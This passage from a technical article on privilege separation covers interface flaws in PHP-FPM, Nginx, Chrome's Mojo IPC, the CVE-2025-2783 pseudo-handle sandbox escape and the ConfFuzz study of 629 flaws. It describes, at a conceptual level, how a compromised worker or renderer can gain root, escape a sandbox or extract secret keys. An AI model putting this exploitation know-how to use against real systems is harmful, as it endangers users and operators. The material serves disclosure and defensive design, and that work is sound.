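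Fol (2021) reported in *PHP-FPM oob R/W in root process leading to privilege escalation* that a compromised worker could replace the pointers, so that the root process did its clearing and marking at whatever address the worker supplied. An attacker could not freely choose what to write, and Fol thought these writes were poor tools for an attack, but he found them sufficient to gain root. A worker could also set the count very high, which would make the root process read past the end of the list and crash.

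This flaw, CVE-2021-21703, had existed for about ten years, since the first version of the scoreboard in PHP 5.3.7 in 2011. NVD's *CVE-2021-21703 Detail* lists the affected versions as 7.3 up to 7.3.31, 7.4 before 7.4.25 and 8.0 before 8.0.12. Earlier versions had the same flaw, but the PHP project no longer supported them.

Fol and the PHP developer assigned to the report disagreed about how severe the flaw was. The developer initially classed it as low because an attacker needed control of a worker first, and thought it mattered mainly to shared hosting. Fol replied that nobody calls a route from an ordinary account to root "low", and that Apache's comparable flaw had scored 7.8 out of 10. PHP's developers do not treat the interpreter as a barrier against people who can already run PHP code. In Fol's view this made the flaw more serious, because PHP-FPM's root process gave those people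 a way to root that they would not otherwise have. He added that most Linux distributions start PHP-FPM as root when it is installed, so an attacker who broke in through any website's code could now take control of the machine. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, accepted that the flaw could lead to root but considered the attack complex because it required another attack first.

The developer moved to a rating of "medium", which seems too low for hosting companies. One operator wrote in the same discussion that hundreds of its servers ran PHP-FPM this way, with a root parent and separate workers for customers. The need for an earlier break-in does reduce the risk for a private server that runs only its owner's code, but, as with OpenSSH's username flaw, the separation is meant to limit what an attacker can do after a break-in.

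An early patch kept the pointers and tested whether each one lay within the range of valid addresses. Fol found that it got one of the limits wrong, by using the size of a pointer where it needed the size of a record. It also missed the functions that cleared and marked the records. He repeated a suggestion from his original report, which was to store the records one after another and do without pointers. The root process can then find any record by arithmetic:

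address of record *i* = start of the records + *i* × size of one record

The root process takes the index *i* from its own information about the worker, so a worker can still change what a record contains but not where the root process reads it.

The developer adopted this design, then found that replacing the count would affect almost every part of the program that used the scoreboard. Most of those parts had no tests, so he wrote some before changing the code. The finished patch of October 2021 removed the pointers and made the root process read the maximum number of workers from its configuration instead of the table.

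On 18 October, five months after the report, the developers merged the patch into PHP 7.4 and later versions. They left out 7.3 at first because its support was about to end and they might never correct a mistake in such a large change. Other PHP developers objected that this would cut short the promised security support. Packagers had meanwhile shipped the patch to thousands of users without complaints, and the project added it to 7.3 on 26 October. Red Hat didn't issue its own fixes until 2022.

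The patch protects the root process, but it doesn't protect the workers from one another. The workers still use the count in shared memory, and the developer expected that a compromised worker could probably still crash or disturb others, including those belonging to different customers. Opcache, a part of PHP, also keeps compiled scripts in shared memory, and one developer wrote that this memory would never be safe against malicious changes. The developers accepted that risk because only workers should use the memory, so a forged entry could not give an attacker root privileges.

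### Nginx: freeing the lock of a crashed worker

Nginx's flaw was in code meant to keep the server running after a worker crashes. Workers use locks to take turns with shared data. If a worker crashes while holding a lock, the other processes may wait for that lock forever. The parent process, called the master, prevents this by releasing any locks the crashed worker held.

Lefeuvre and colleagues tested this arrangement in a wider study of interface flaws. They found that the master relied on a lock record that the worker could corrupt, and that the fault was about a decade old. In Sysoev's Nginx source code, the record contains a pointer to the lock's current value. If a compromised worker changed the pointer and then crashed, the master would follow it to the wrong place while trying to clean up.

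The consequences were small because of how Nginx releases a lock. A lock contains the process ID of its holder, or zero if it is free. In the Nginx source code, the ordinary unlock function writes zero only if the stored number matches the calling process's ID. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, the master's forced release likewise overwrites bytes only if they match the crashed worker's process ID. An attacker would therefore have to find a place in the master's memory that already held that ID, and could only overwrite it there.

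Nginx needs this comparison even when no worker is compromised, because without it the master might release a lock that a healthy worker was still using. The comparison limited the attack by accident, much as OpenSSH's flag for deciding logins did in 2015. Lefeuvre and colleagues rated the impact as low but warned that less restricted flaws were realistic at such an interface, and the Apache and PHP-FPM cases support that warning.

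### Choosing what to keep out of shared memory

In each server, the parent relied on a value because the program's own code had written it. The parent stored Apache's bucket numbers and PHP-FPM's pointers for its own use, and the workers didn't need to change them. Programmers know to check what a visitor sends, but checking a number that the same program stored earlier looks like wasted work, because if no process has been compromised, only a bug elsewhere could make it wrong.

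Copying the value into private memory before checking it would not have been enough in any of the three cases, because the value could already have been false when the parent copied it. The parent would also have needed something reliable to check the copy against.

A bounds check on Apache's bucket number would have stopped the memory error. A compromised worker could still have put its replacement in the wrong bucket, but that is a much smaller problem. A range check would not have helped with the process IDs in the 2002 and 2007 vulnerabilities, because the ID of any running program would pass it. The parent has to compare those IDs with its own list of the workers it started.

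Addresses are harder to check than numbers, as the early PHP-FPM patch showed, so it is safer to keep pointers out of memory that workers can write. If the workers never need to change a value, the parent doesn't have to check it at all, because it can store the value privately, calculate it or take it from the configuration. The final repairs to Apache and PHP-FPM both work this way.

The parent still needs some information that only the workers can provide, such as whether they are busy, and a compromised worker can report it falsely. Fol noted that a worker could stop the service by marking every record in PHP-FPM's table as taken or by holding the table's lock. The parent can limit the effect of false reports by using what workers report only to decide how many workers to run.

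Locks are harder to protect because every process that shares one must be able to change it. The Nginx master could keep the pointer in private memory and share only the number that shows who holds the lock. This would stop a worker from sending the master to a false address, but the worker could still set the lock so that other processes wait. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that no existing framework for dividing programs dealt with corrupted locks, and concluded that developers would have to redesign how the parts cooperate.

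## Chrome: a browser process that must not believe its web pages' processes

OpenSSH's monitor needs only a short table of requests because its main job is to log one user in. A web browser needs a much longer table. Web pages have legitimate uses for the network, saved passwords, the microphone, the user's location and storage on disk, and Chrome's developers keep adding features that need new requests.

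Chrome's *renderer* processes interpret web pages and run their JavaScript. Each renderer runs in a *sandbox*, which restricts its access to most of the computer's resources. The *browser process* runs outside the sandbox with Chrome's full rights. It handles the user interface, supervises the renderers and acts on their requests, so it is the monitor and they are the workers. The processes exchange messages through Mojo, Chrome's system for inter-process communication.

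Chromium's *IPC Reviews*, a guide for developers of the open-source project behind Chrome, compares the browser process to an operating system's kernel and the messages it accepts to system calls. A kernel has to handle calls from any program with any arguments, and Chrome's message handlers (the functions that act on incoming messages) have to do the same. If someone has a mail site and a bank open at once, Chrome has to stop them from reading each other's data, because the real kernel treats them as one browser run by one user and cannot tell the two websites apart.

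Browsers tell websites apart by *origin*, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. The same-origin policy generally stops a page's scripts from reading another origin's data. The renderer enforces part of this policy, and that part fails once an attacker controls the renderer. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that the attacker can run any machine code inside the sandbox and forge messages to the browser process.

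Chrome therefore puts different sites in different renderers, which is called Site Isolation. A *site* is broader than an origin and includes, for example, every https address under example.com. If the mail site and the bank shared a renderer, an attacker who took it over could send requests on behalf of both, and the browser process could not tell which to refuse. According to the document, only some sites get their own renderer on Android, where resources are scarcer, mainly those where the user has entered a password.

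### A method that returns cookies for any address

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser. Many sites use one to recognize a user who has logged in, so a thief who copies it can often act as that user. Chromium's guide to IPC review gives this example of a flawed interface, slightly simplified here:

GetCookies(url) → string

The renderer sends an address, and the browser process returns the cookies for it. An uncompromised renderer sends only the address of a page it is displaying. For example, if it is showing the user's mail, it requests cookies for the mail site and not for the user's bank.

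A compromised renderer for the mail site can send the bank's address, and then the address of every other site the user visits. Each message is well formed, and the method correctly returns the cookies for the address it receives. But the request is over-broad, and it makes the browser process a confused deputy, because the browser process is allowed to read every cookie and the mail site is not.

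Chrome's repair is to give a renderer access only to a cookie manager for origins within its own site. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user opens the mail site. The browser process chooses a renderer for the page and records which site that renderer serves.
2. The browser process creates a cookie manager for that site and gives the renderer a connection to it.
3. When the page needs its cookies, the renderer asks over that connection, and the cookie manager answers only for the mail site.

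The method in the example could then shrink to:

GetCookies() → string

The renderer has no way to specify the bank's address and no connection to a cookie manager that serves the bank. The connection it does have works like one of Hardy's capabilities, since it both identifies the data and authorizes the renderer to use that data.

Chrome's developers could instead have kept the address and compared it with the renderer's site. That would work, but every method that accepts an address would then need the comparison, including methods added years later. With the narrower interface, the browser process sets the site once, when it creates the cookie manager. OpenSSH's developers made a similar choice in 2015 when they deleted the second username instead of checking it.

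A compromised mail renderer can still read many of the mail site's own cookies, but Chromium tries to withhold those marked HttpOnly. A web server uses this mark to keep a cookie away from the page's scripts. When the browser passes a server's response to the renderer, Mojo leaves the cookies out of the headers.

### Identity from the browser's own records

An older version of Chromium's guidelines for Mojo says that only the browser process should control policy, including permissions, addresses and origins. The browser process should already know which origin each renderer is working for, so the guidelines say that a method requiring the renderer to send its origin has "a conceptual error" and quite possibly a vulnerability.

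When a page asks for the user's location, the browser process takes the page's origin from its own records. If it used the origin supplied by the renderer, a hostile page could ask for permission in the name of a map service the user trusts. The password manager also uses the browser's records to decide which credentials a page may read or change.

Some messages still include an origin, which the browser process must check. The function CanAccessDataForOrigin tests whether the renderer may claim that origin, for instance by comparing it with the site the browser process has locked the renderer to. Chrome uses this check for stored data, saved passwords and messages between pages. A renderer sends network requests through an object that the browser process creates, with the permitted origin fixed inside it. Chrome's network service compares each request with that origin, so a renderer cannot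 pass off its request as another site's.

The browser's records depend partly on the renderer. When a renderer loads a new page, it reports the page's origin and address. The browser process checks that the renderer could legitimately hold that page and kills the renderer if it could not. The threat-model document describes unfinished work to calculate the origin in the browser process before the page loads. The Mojo guidelines also mention "subtle races", or timing errors, in reading the recorded origin. The record is still much harder to forge than an entry in Apache's scoreboard, because the browser process checks each report on arrival.

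The same document lists several gaps. A site can mark a cookie as SameSite to keep the browser from sending it with requests from other sites, but Chrome did not yet enforce this against a compromised renderer. Chrome also did not fully prevent such a renderer from faking user clicks, which could let a page open any number of pop-up windows.

Chrome also deliberately trusts one kind of renderer, the one that runs the interface of DevTools, its tools for inspecting pages. The browser process accepts that renderer's claims about origins. The Chromium project argues that distrusting its messages would add no protection, because anyone who controlled DevTools could already read all the inspected page's cookies and run scripts in any part of the page. This argument is reasonable as long as no website's code gets into that renderer, and Chrome always runs DevTools and websites in separate processes.

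The browser process cannot rely on checks made inside the renderer, even a check of whether a feature is switched on. Chrome often ships experimental features that are off by default. If only the renderer checked that setting, a compromised renderer could turn the feature on and reach code that the developers had not finished securing.

### Messages with no room for a malformed value

Knowing who sent a message doesn't make its contents safe. Mojo checks the form of each message against a declared interface, and if a value fails to decode, the handler never runs. Developers can also choose types that allow fewer bad values, so the handler has fewer to check for. The first example below comes from the guide to IPC review, and the other two from the Mojo guidelines, which use a goat teleporter as their example.

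| Loose design | What a compromised renderer could do | Tighter design |
|---|---|---|
| A list of numbers for a point in space | Send two numbers, or four | A record with the fields x, y and z |
| Separate lists of a picture's red, green, blue and transparency values | Send lists of different lengths | One list of pixels, each with all four values |
| One call to set the start, one to set the end, and one to teleport the goat | Teleport the goat before setting either place | One call that takes both places and returns a teleporter |

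The teleporter example addresses the problem behind OpenSSH's use-after-free, in which valid requests arrived in an unexpected order. The loose design states only in a comment that callers must set both places first, and a compromised renderer can ignore it. In the tighter design, the renderer gets a teleporter only after supplying both places.

Types can't remove every check. A picture's width and height may each be acceptable while their product is too large for the variable that holds it. The program could then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it, so the handler also has to check that the multiplication doesn't overflow.

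A well-formed value can also be harmful. The guidelines describe a renderer that asks the browser process to save a download as ~/.bashrc, a file of commands that many Unix systems run when the user opens a terminal. No general type for file paths would reject this, because it is an ordinary path. Under the guidelines, the browser process should accept only a bare file name and treat any path with a folder in it as a sign that the renderer is compromised.

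A handler that receives a message no uncompromised renderer would send can report it as bad, and Mojo then kills the renderer. OpenSSH's monitor terminates itself in the same situation, but Chrome's browser process serves every open page, so it terminates the renderer instead.

### Human review of every interface change

No type can show that a perfectly good address for the bank came from the mail page. Somebody has to notice that the method shouldn't accept it, and Chromium therefore expects a security reviewer to examine each change to IPC. This is separate from the security review of a new feature, which looks at the design at a high level. The IPC reviewer looks at the implementation and asks:

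- Which processes are at the two ends, which way does the data flow, and is either end untrustworthy?
- What does the change newly allow an untrustworthy process to do? Could an attacker use it to fetch another page's cookies or write to arbitrary files?
- What breaks if the sender supplies malicious input?

Reviewers often need the code on both sides to answer these questions, so Chromium asks developers not to submit an interface before writing its handler. It also tells them not to merge even simple changes before review.

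Review works only if every message goes through an interface that reviewers can find. Chromium's *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* forbids features that let a web page's scripts send messages straight to Chrome's user interface. The renderer must use Mojo for all outgoing communication, and Mojo's interface files go through IPC review. Chrome has other channels for apps that embed web pages, but general browser features may not use them.

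IPC review takes time because developers have to explain where data comes from and how much privilege each process has, in terms that someone outside their project can follow. They may also have to revise a change substantially if they bring in the IPC reviewer after everyone else has approved it. Under the heading "IPC review is slow!", the guide advises developers of large features to contact the reviewers directly.

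It also concedes that reviewers often lack specialist knowledge of the area, such as graphics or accessibility, and that a large feature is hard to judge one change at a time. Changes that each look safe could still combine into an unsafe interface. Reviewers may also not know how the operating system treats a particular value, and in 2025 attackers exploited a flaw of that kind.

### CVE-2025-2783: a handle that changed its meaning

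In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected infections on the computers of people who had clicked links in emailed invitations to the Primakov Readings, a scientific forum. The attackers sent the invitations to media outlets, universities, government bodies and financial institutions in Russia. A victim only had to open the linked page in Chrome or a related browser. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* calls the campaign Operation ForumTroll, concludes that its main purpose was espionage, and attributes the tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly named Hacking Team.

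The attack needed two flaws, one to run code in the renderer and another to escape the sandbox. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Chrome Sandbox Escape Zero-Day Caught by Kaspersky* also describes such a pair. Kaspersky never obtained the first exploit but captured the second, which used CVE-2025-2783. Google fixed that flaw in Chrome 134.0.6998.177 for Windows. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) describes it only as an incorrect handle "provided in unspecified circumstances in Mojo".

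A *handle* is a number that a Windows process uses to refer to something the system manages, such as a file, another process or a thread (one sequence of instructions running inside a process). Like a Unix file descriptor, a handle has meaning only within its own process. The Windows function DuplicateHandle can create a handle in another process that refers to the same thing. Sandboxed renderers may lack the rights to pass handles to other processes, so the browser process does it for them.

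Windows also has *pseudo handles*, fixed numbers such as −1 for the current process and −2 for the current thread. A program can use them without opening anything first, which made them convenient and fast on older computers.

The flaw arose because the number −2 refers to the current thread of whichever process uses it. When the browser process received −2 from a renderer and passed it to DuplicateHandle, Windows produced a real handle to one of the browser process's own threads. The browser process then gave that handle to the renderer. A process that holds such a handle can take control of the thread, and the attackers used this to run their code outside the sandbox.

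The browser process was a confused deputy. The renderer had no authority over the browser process's threads, but the browser process used its own authority over them because of a number the renderer sent. The result was worse than in Hardy's story because the deputy gave away control of itself. An ordinary handle works much like a capability, since a process can use only the handles it holds. A pseudo handle works like one of Hardy's file names, because any process can write the number −2 and its meaning depends on which process looks it up.

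Chrome's developers already knew that pseudo handles were a hazard, but their code rejected −1 and not −2. Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows* explains one danger of −1, which some Windows functions also return on failure. If the browser process failed to open a file and didn't notice, it might duplicate −1 and send the renderer a handle to the browser process itself.

Firefox had a similar fault. Mozilla's public bug report, *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue*, begins with a Firefox developer puzzling over Google's "odd description" of the flaw. Chrome's patch did not apply directly because Firefox used an older version of Mojo, but Firefox's own code for passing handles followed the same pattern. Mozilla rated the Firefox flaw, CVE-2025-2857, critical and released a fix.

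Before releasing the fix, its developers also checked other places where Firefox duplicated handles from less trusted processes. They considered a duplicate dangerous if the privileged process might use it unsafely or pass it back to its sender. They found one of the calls to be "Weird, but safe".

Mozilla's engineers also found that Windows treats −1 and −2 inconsistently. A privileged process that duplicates −1 from another process gets a handle to that process, as Microsoft's documentation says, but if it duplicates −2 it gets a handle to its own thread, which the documentation did not mention. A programmer could reasonably have assumed that duplicating a handle only gives access to something the other process could already reach.

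The Mozilla engineer who handled the bug at first doubted that Microsoft was at fault. After testing the function, he asked Microsoft to change it so that every program using it would be safe. Microsoft replied that it planned to clarify the documentation, and he understood that the function would stay as it was. Other Windows programs therefore have to make the check themselves, and Kaspersky expects similar flaws remain in some of them.

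Chrome's patch extended the check to all pseudo handles and applied it to incoming and outgoing messages. Under Chromium's guidelines, developers should now avoid bare handles where they can and use the ScopedHandle type, which rejects pseudo handles. The repair follows the same principle as the record with fields x, y and z. IPC review might well have missed the flaw, since the error was in the library that carries Mojo's messages, beneath the interfaces that individual features define. To spot the error, a reviewer would also have had to know about behaviour that Microsoft had not documented.

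A second escape through Mojo on Windows followed within weeks. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that a researcher known as Micky disclosed CVE-2025-4609 to Google on 22 April 2025 and received the highest reward in Chrome's programme. Google patched the flaw in mid-May. Alex Gough, who works on Chrome's platform security, describes both flaws as logic bugs, meaning errors in what a program decides to do, in the summary of his talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*. He says that only such bugs will remain once developers have fixed all memory errors. A safer programming language would not have prevented the −2 flaw, because the code handled its memory correctly.

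### Sandbox escapes in 2026

Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), which announced Chrome 153 in September, lists 230 security fixes. Four are for comparable flaws, which Google labels "Confused deputy", in the code for background downloads, loading pages in advance, transferring data (as in drag and drop) and full-screen display. Google labels more than 60 other flaws as missing or incorrect authorization, though some of these may not involve a renderer's request to the browser process.

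The data-transfer flaw is the most similar to the one in Operation ForumTroll. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87582* (2026), an attacker who had already compromised a renderer could potentially use it to run code outside the sandbox. Google itself found the flaw in April. Its notes do not explain how the browser process went wrong, and Google often restricts bug details until most users have updated.

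Two earlier flaws in 2026 might also have let a compromised renderer escape. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11056* describes a failure to validate untrusted input in Site Isolation on Windows, which Google fixed in Chrome 149. Averlon's *CVE-2026-14109* describes insufficient policy enforcement in Mojo, fixed in Chrome 150. Chromium rated the first as medium and the second as low, while Averlon lists both as critical, at 9.6 out of 10. Chromium's ratings may be lower because an attacker must compromise a renderer first, the same consideration that divided Fol and PHP's developers.

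Attackers do meet that condition. Markovic's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) counts seven Chrome flaws that attackers had exploited that year before Google patched them. The seventh, an error in the JavaScript engine, let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox, so the attacker would need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The person who found the flaw received $2,500, a hundredth of Micky's reward. eSecurity Planet's *Google Patches Exploited Chrome Zero-Day* (2026) reported another exploited flaw in November.

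The number of known flaws has risen steeply. Chrome 143 had 13 security fixes in December 2025, according to a copy of Google's notes published by Mondoo (2025). Google (2026) listed 370 in a single update to Chrome 151 the following July. More thorough searching probably accounts for much of the increase. Google itself reported most of the 230 flaws listed for Chrome 153, and the list also credits Big Sleep and Codex Security, AI tools from Google and OpenAI. If more thorough searching does explain the increase, earlier reviews missed many flaws that had been in Chrome for some time.

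## Measuring interface flaws across 25 programs

People found the flaws in OpenSSH, Apache and Chrome one at a time, in programs that were already divided. Such cases don't show how common the flaws are, or what would happen if developers divided many more programs. To investigate both questions, Lefeuvre and colleagues wrote a tool called ConfFuzz and applied it to 25 popular programs in a 2022 study, including Apache, Nginx and the video converter FFmpeg. They picked places where a developer might divide each program, such as the boundary between the drawing program Inkscape and the library it uses to read PNG pictures. They then tested what a compromised part on one side could do to the other if the developer isolated the two without changing what passes between them.

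### Fuzzing at a boundary inside a program

*Fuzzing* means automatically feeding a program large amounts of malformed data and watching for crashes. An ordinary fuzzer supplies the data from outside, for example as a damaged picture file. ConfFuzz works inside the running program, between two of its parts, and treats one of them as compromised. It can attack in two directions:

- In a *sandbox* scenario, the program calls an untrusted part, such as a library that decodes pictures. The compromised library can return false results and alter any data it shares with the program. It can also pass false arguments to *callbacks*, which are functions that the program gives the library to call.
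- In a *safebox* scenario, an untrusted program calls a protected part, such as a library that holds secret keys. The program can pass false arguments, alter shared data and return false results from its own callbacks. OpenSSH's monitor is in a similar position when it receives requests from a compromised worker.

A test runs as follows:

1. ConfFuzz reads the debugging information in the compiled program to learn which functions cross the boundary and what types of data they carry.
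2. The researcher gives the program a normal job that uses the boundary, such as converting a picture.
3. When data crosses the boundary, ConfFuzz may change it. It might point an address at unused memory, replace a number with the largest possible one, overwrite part of a record, or substitute a different kind of object.
4. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory, reports any crash. ConfFuzz ignores crashes in which the compromised part only damaged itself, and groups the others by the chain of function calls that led to them.
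5. ConfFuzz repeats the crash with fewer changes until it knows which ones were necessary. It also shifts the changed values slightly. If the address of the faulty access shifts too, an attacker can probably choose that address.

At first ConfFuzz changes data at every opportunity, so the program tends to crash early. When new crashes become rare, ConfFuzz interferes less with the early calls so that the program gets further.

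### Leakage, corruption and timing

Lefeuvre and colleagues call these flaws *compartment interface vulnerabilities* and divide them into three classes, with eight types in all. ConfFuzz did not test for every type.

| Class | What the trusted part does wrong | What ConfFuzz tested |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Reveals its memory addresses, or private data such as keys | Nothing |
| Data corruption | Uses a false address, a false size or position, or a damaged object | All three types |
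| Timing and ordering | Accepts calls in the wrong order, relies on a lock that the other side has altered, or uses a shared value that has changed since the check | Order and locks in part, by skipping calls and altering locks |

PHP-FPM's pointers and Apache's bucket number are examples of data corruption. Data can also leak by accident. Compilers often leave unused bytes between the fields of a record, and if a program shares the whole record, those bytes may still contain private data from an earlier use of the same memory.

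No existing tool for dividing programs dealt with all eight types. The most complete was RLBox, which Firefox uses to isolate libraries. It makes developers write a check before using a value from an isolated library, but it cannot verify that the check is correct.

### The 629 flaws

ConfFuzz produced these results:

| Direction | Scenarios | Crashes | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: an untrusted part attacks its caller | 31 | 5,508 | 379 |
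| Safebox: an untrusted caller attacks a protected part | 8 | 9,863 | 250 |
| Total | 39 | 15,371 | 629 |

The protected parts had more flaws per scenario, about 31 against 12. But one encryption library, libgcrypt, accounts for 105 of the 250.

In more than three quarters of the scenarios, the compromised part could make the other part write to memory incorrectly. Every safebox scenario had at least one flaw that let the attacker choose which memory the protected part read, and this defeats the purpose of isolating a secret. Nearly half of the 629 flaws could make a program use a null pointer, which normally just crashes it, though some of those also had worse effects.

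Sixteen of the 39 scenarios were uses that the designers of 12 isolation tools had proposed for their tools in earlier research. Only two of those tools protected against any of the interface flaws. One of the others, Cali, can move libghostscript, a library with a history of serious flaws, out of the picture converter ImageMagick and into a separate process. But ImageMagick gives the library a callback that copies a message into memory, and the library chooses the message, its length and the destination. A compromised libghostscript could therefore use this legitimate callback to overwrite ImageMagick's memory from inside its sandbox.

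### One function with 71 flaws

Lefeuvre and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of functions in an interface and the number of flaws (the coefficient was below 0.1 in size, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). When ImageMagick performed the same kind of conversion with two picture libraries, the PNG library had 44 flaws and the TIFF library had 14, although the test reached similar numbers of functions in each.

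The complexity of the data that crossed the boundary mattered more. Apache lets administrators add plug-in modules, and the researchers tested one that displays Markdown, a simple text format, as web pages. The boundary between Apache and this module consists of a single function, and ConfFuzz found 71 flaws there. Apache uses that function to pass the module a record of the visitor's request. The record has more than 75 fields, most of them pointers, and many lead to further records about the connection, the server, its memory and its locks. Most modules need only a few of the fields, but a compromised module can alter all of them.

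The module uses a library, libmarkdown, to process the text. Isolating the library instead of the module gives a boundary with four functions, where ConfFuzz found 13 flaws, about 5.5 times fewer than at the module's boundary. The library has no access to Apache's request record. With this split, the module's own code stays on the trusted side, but the researchers considered the protection comparable.

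Plug-in interfaces expose a server's internal records for speed and to let modules do many different jobs. ConfFuzz tested five of these interfaces, in Apache, Nginx, lighttpd and Redis, and they accounted for more than half of the sandbox flaws that involved reading the wrong memory. These results are evidence against the assumption, made by some earlier researchers, that a program already built from modules would be easy to divide safely.

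False data can also travel beyond the part that first receives it. In about a third of the sandbox scenarios, the compromised part could crash more than one other part. For example, the HTTP/2 library used by the file-transfer program curl gave curl a false address and length. curl passed them unchecked to its encryption library, libssl, which crashed even though the two libraries never communicate directly.

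About 42 per cent of the crashes needed more than one change to the data. In many of the sandbox cases, the first change made an operation appear to have failed. The program then ran its error-handling code, which used a second altered value. Developers who check only the code that runs when a call succeeds would miss these flaws.

### A key store that gives up its key

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library unrelated to OpenSSH, holds the secret keys with which many web servers prove their identity. At least eight studies had proposed protecting these keys by isolating the library or part of it. Some drew the boundary around all of libssl, the part of OpenSSL that handles secure connections, while others isolated only the internal functions that use the keys. Researchers considered the smaller boundary stronger because it leaves less code to trust and keeps errors elsewhere in libssl,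 such as the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, from exposing the keys. Lefeuvre and colleagues could extract keys across either boundary, using only a single flaw in each case.

At the larger boundary, the program and the library share complicated settings records. Some contain the addresses of functions that the library calls, so a compromised program can control which code the library runs.

The smaller boundary fails for a simpler reason. One of the encryption functions takes the memory locations of the text to encrypt, the key and the output. This is reasonable in an undivided program, where the caller may read all three anyway. After the division, the caller may no longer read the secret key, but it still chooses all three locations. It can therefore have the function encrypt the secret key under another key it already knows, then decrypt the output to recover the secret.

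The function is a confused deputy, and the memory address has the same role as the file name in Hardy's story. Checking that the address is valid would not help, because the secret key's address is also valid. The key store has to record where its keys are, reject any text or result area that overlaps them, and control how callers create and load keys. The original function keeps no such records, so the interface needs a redesign. The researchers expected that repairing the larger boundary would come close to rewriting OpenSSL. OpenSSH's monitor avoids the problem because the worker sends it a hash to sign and never an address.

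ConfFuzz also found a flaw that an attacker could reach without first compromising any part of the program. The program sudo lets permitted users run commands as root, and the researchers tested what would happen if a developer isolated its password check. The checking function read and changed the password's ninth byte without checking the password's length, so anyone who typed fewer than eight characters could make sudo access memory outside the password. The error, now listed as CVE-2022-43995, was about ten years old. The researchers also tested the existing division between Nginx's master and workers, where they found the lock flaw described earlier.

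### Interfaces that only take input

ConfFuzz found no flaws in three of the 39 scenarios. Two of these used the libxml2 library's functions for writing XML files. In one, the DNS server Bind9 saved its statistics, and the other ran the library's own tests. In the third scenario, su, a program for switching users, sent log entries to the libaudit library.

In all three, data travels only from the program to the library, so a compromised library cannot give the program false data. The researchers confirmed by hand that no such flaws were possible there. The output is still unprotected, since a compromised logging library could leave out an entry or write a false one.

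Most interfaces have to return something. For these, Lefeuvre and colleagues give eight guidelines:

1. Keep memory and other resources separate, and have each part allocate and release its own.
2. Copy every object that crosses the boundary, so that the other side cannot change it later.
3. Simplify what crosses. If the trusted part cannot safely check an object, keep the object private and offer functions that carry out individual operations on it.
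4. Have the trusted part allocate the memory for data it will receive, because it then knows how much fits.
5. Make the trusted functions safe even when the other side calls several at once.
6. State the order in which calls must arrive, and enforce it.
7. Clear memory before sharing it, including the unused bytes between fields.
8. Check incoming data before doing anything else with it, including acting on an error code.

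The first guideline addresses 102 flaws in which a compromised part could misuse the functions that allocate and release memory. It also recommends that two parts needing the same file exchange its path and open it separately. This avoids sharing the complicated record that C programs keep for an open file, but it can repeat the mistake of Hardy's compiler, which opened a file that somebody else had named. A trusted part that follows this advice must therefore also check that the other part is allowed to use the file. If the parts are separate processes, passing a descriptor, as OpenSSH does, would avoid both problems.

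The eighth guideline is also hard to follow everywhere. In the curl example, the code that first receives the data may lack the information needed to check it against libssl's requirements, so someone has to plan the checks for the whole program.

### What the count includes and misses

Most of the 629 flaws are predictions, because in nearly every scenario the released program had no boundary for an attacker to cross. The count estimates how much repair work a developer would face when isolating existing code. It is still a fair test of tools advertised as able to divide a program with little or no change to its source code.

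ConfFuzz counts crashes as distinct flaws if different chains of function calls led to them, so one unsafe record may count many times if the program uses it in many places. Lefeuvre and colleagues say that most of an interface's flaws often trace back to a handful of objects. The 71 flaws in Apache's module interface therefore probably result from far fewer design decisions.

In other respects the count is too low, because ConfFuzz tested each program with a limited set of jobs and settings. For example, the test of bzip2, a compression program, only decompressed files. ConfFuzz reached 3 of 72 functions in one scenario and every function in others. This uneven coverage does not seem to explain why some interfaces had more flaws than others, because the number of functions reached had almost no correlation with the number of flaws. ConfFuzz also found all the flaws in libmarkdown's interface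 that RLBox's developers had already dealt with, plus one more that came from a difference in library versions.

ConfFuzz's largest gap is that it recognizes only misuse of memory, because it relies on AddressSanitizer to report errors. It would have missed the swapped username in OpenSSH, where the monitor used its memory correctly but logged in the wrong person. It would also have missed a request for another website's cookies. ConfFuzz could show that OpenSSL's functions used addresses without checking them, but recognizing that one of those addresses might be the secret key's required understanding what the function was for.

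ConfFuzz tested the order of calls only by skipping some calls, and it reported no ordering flaws. OpenSSH's use-after-free shows that such flaws do occur.

### Whose job is the interface?

In their 2024 survey, published at a conference in 2025, Lefeuvre and colleagues reviewed 211 research works and 61 programs in use. They found that most designers of isolation tools leave interface safety to others, assuming either that whoever drew the boundary chose a safe one or that the application's developers have already secured it. They call this separation of isolation from interface safety a "widespread misconception".

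The paper argues that some checks need information that only the isolation tool has. For example, an application may not be able to tell whether an address belongs to the other part unless the tool reveals which memory each part owns. The tool can also copy shared data automatically, refuse to compile code that lacks a check, or enforce the order of calls.

This is convincing for addresses and ordering, but a general tool cannot determine that the username in one request must match the username in an earlier one. Similarly, the survey finds that tools that automate more of the division capture less of the program's meaning, so they are less able to prevent confused deputies. It also notes that researchers assume interfaces are free of high-level logic errors, which does not hold in practice.

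In all 61 working programs in the survey, developers had drawn the boundaries by hand, usually dividing the program into two or three parts. In most of these programs, the parts exchange messages, whereas newer research tools more often use shared memory and make a call across the boundary look like an ordinary function call. This makes it easier to divide an existing program but also to overlook the new boundary.

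### Newer searches for interface flaws

A fuzzer can find only the flaws that its test jobs reach. *Static analysis* examines code without running it, so it can cover code that a test would miss, but it may report flaws that could never occur. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Attack Surface in Device Driver Isolation Frameworks*, used it to study Linux drivers, the pieces of kernel code that operate hardware. They assumed that each driver was isolated from the rest of the kernel and counted the ways a compromised driver could still do harm. The average was 33 per driver, and large drivers had more than 100. Additional protections, such as restricting the paths that execution can take, reduced the average only to about 28.

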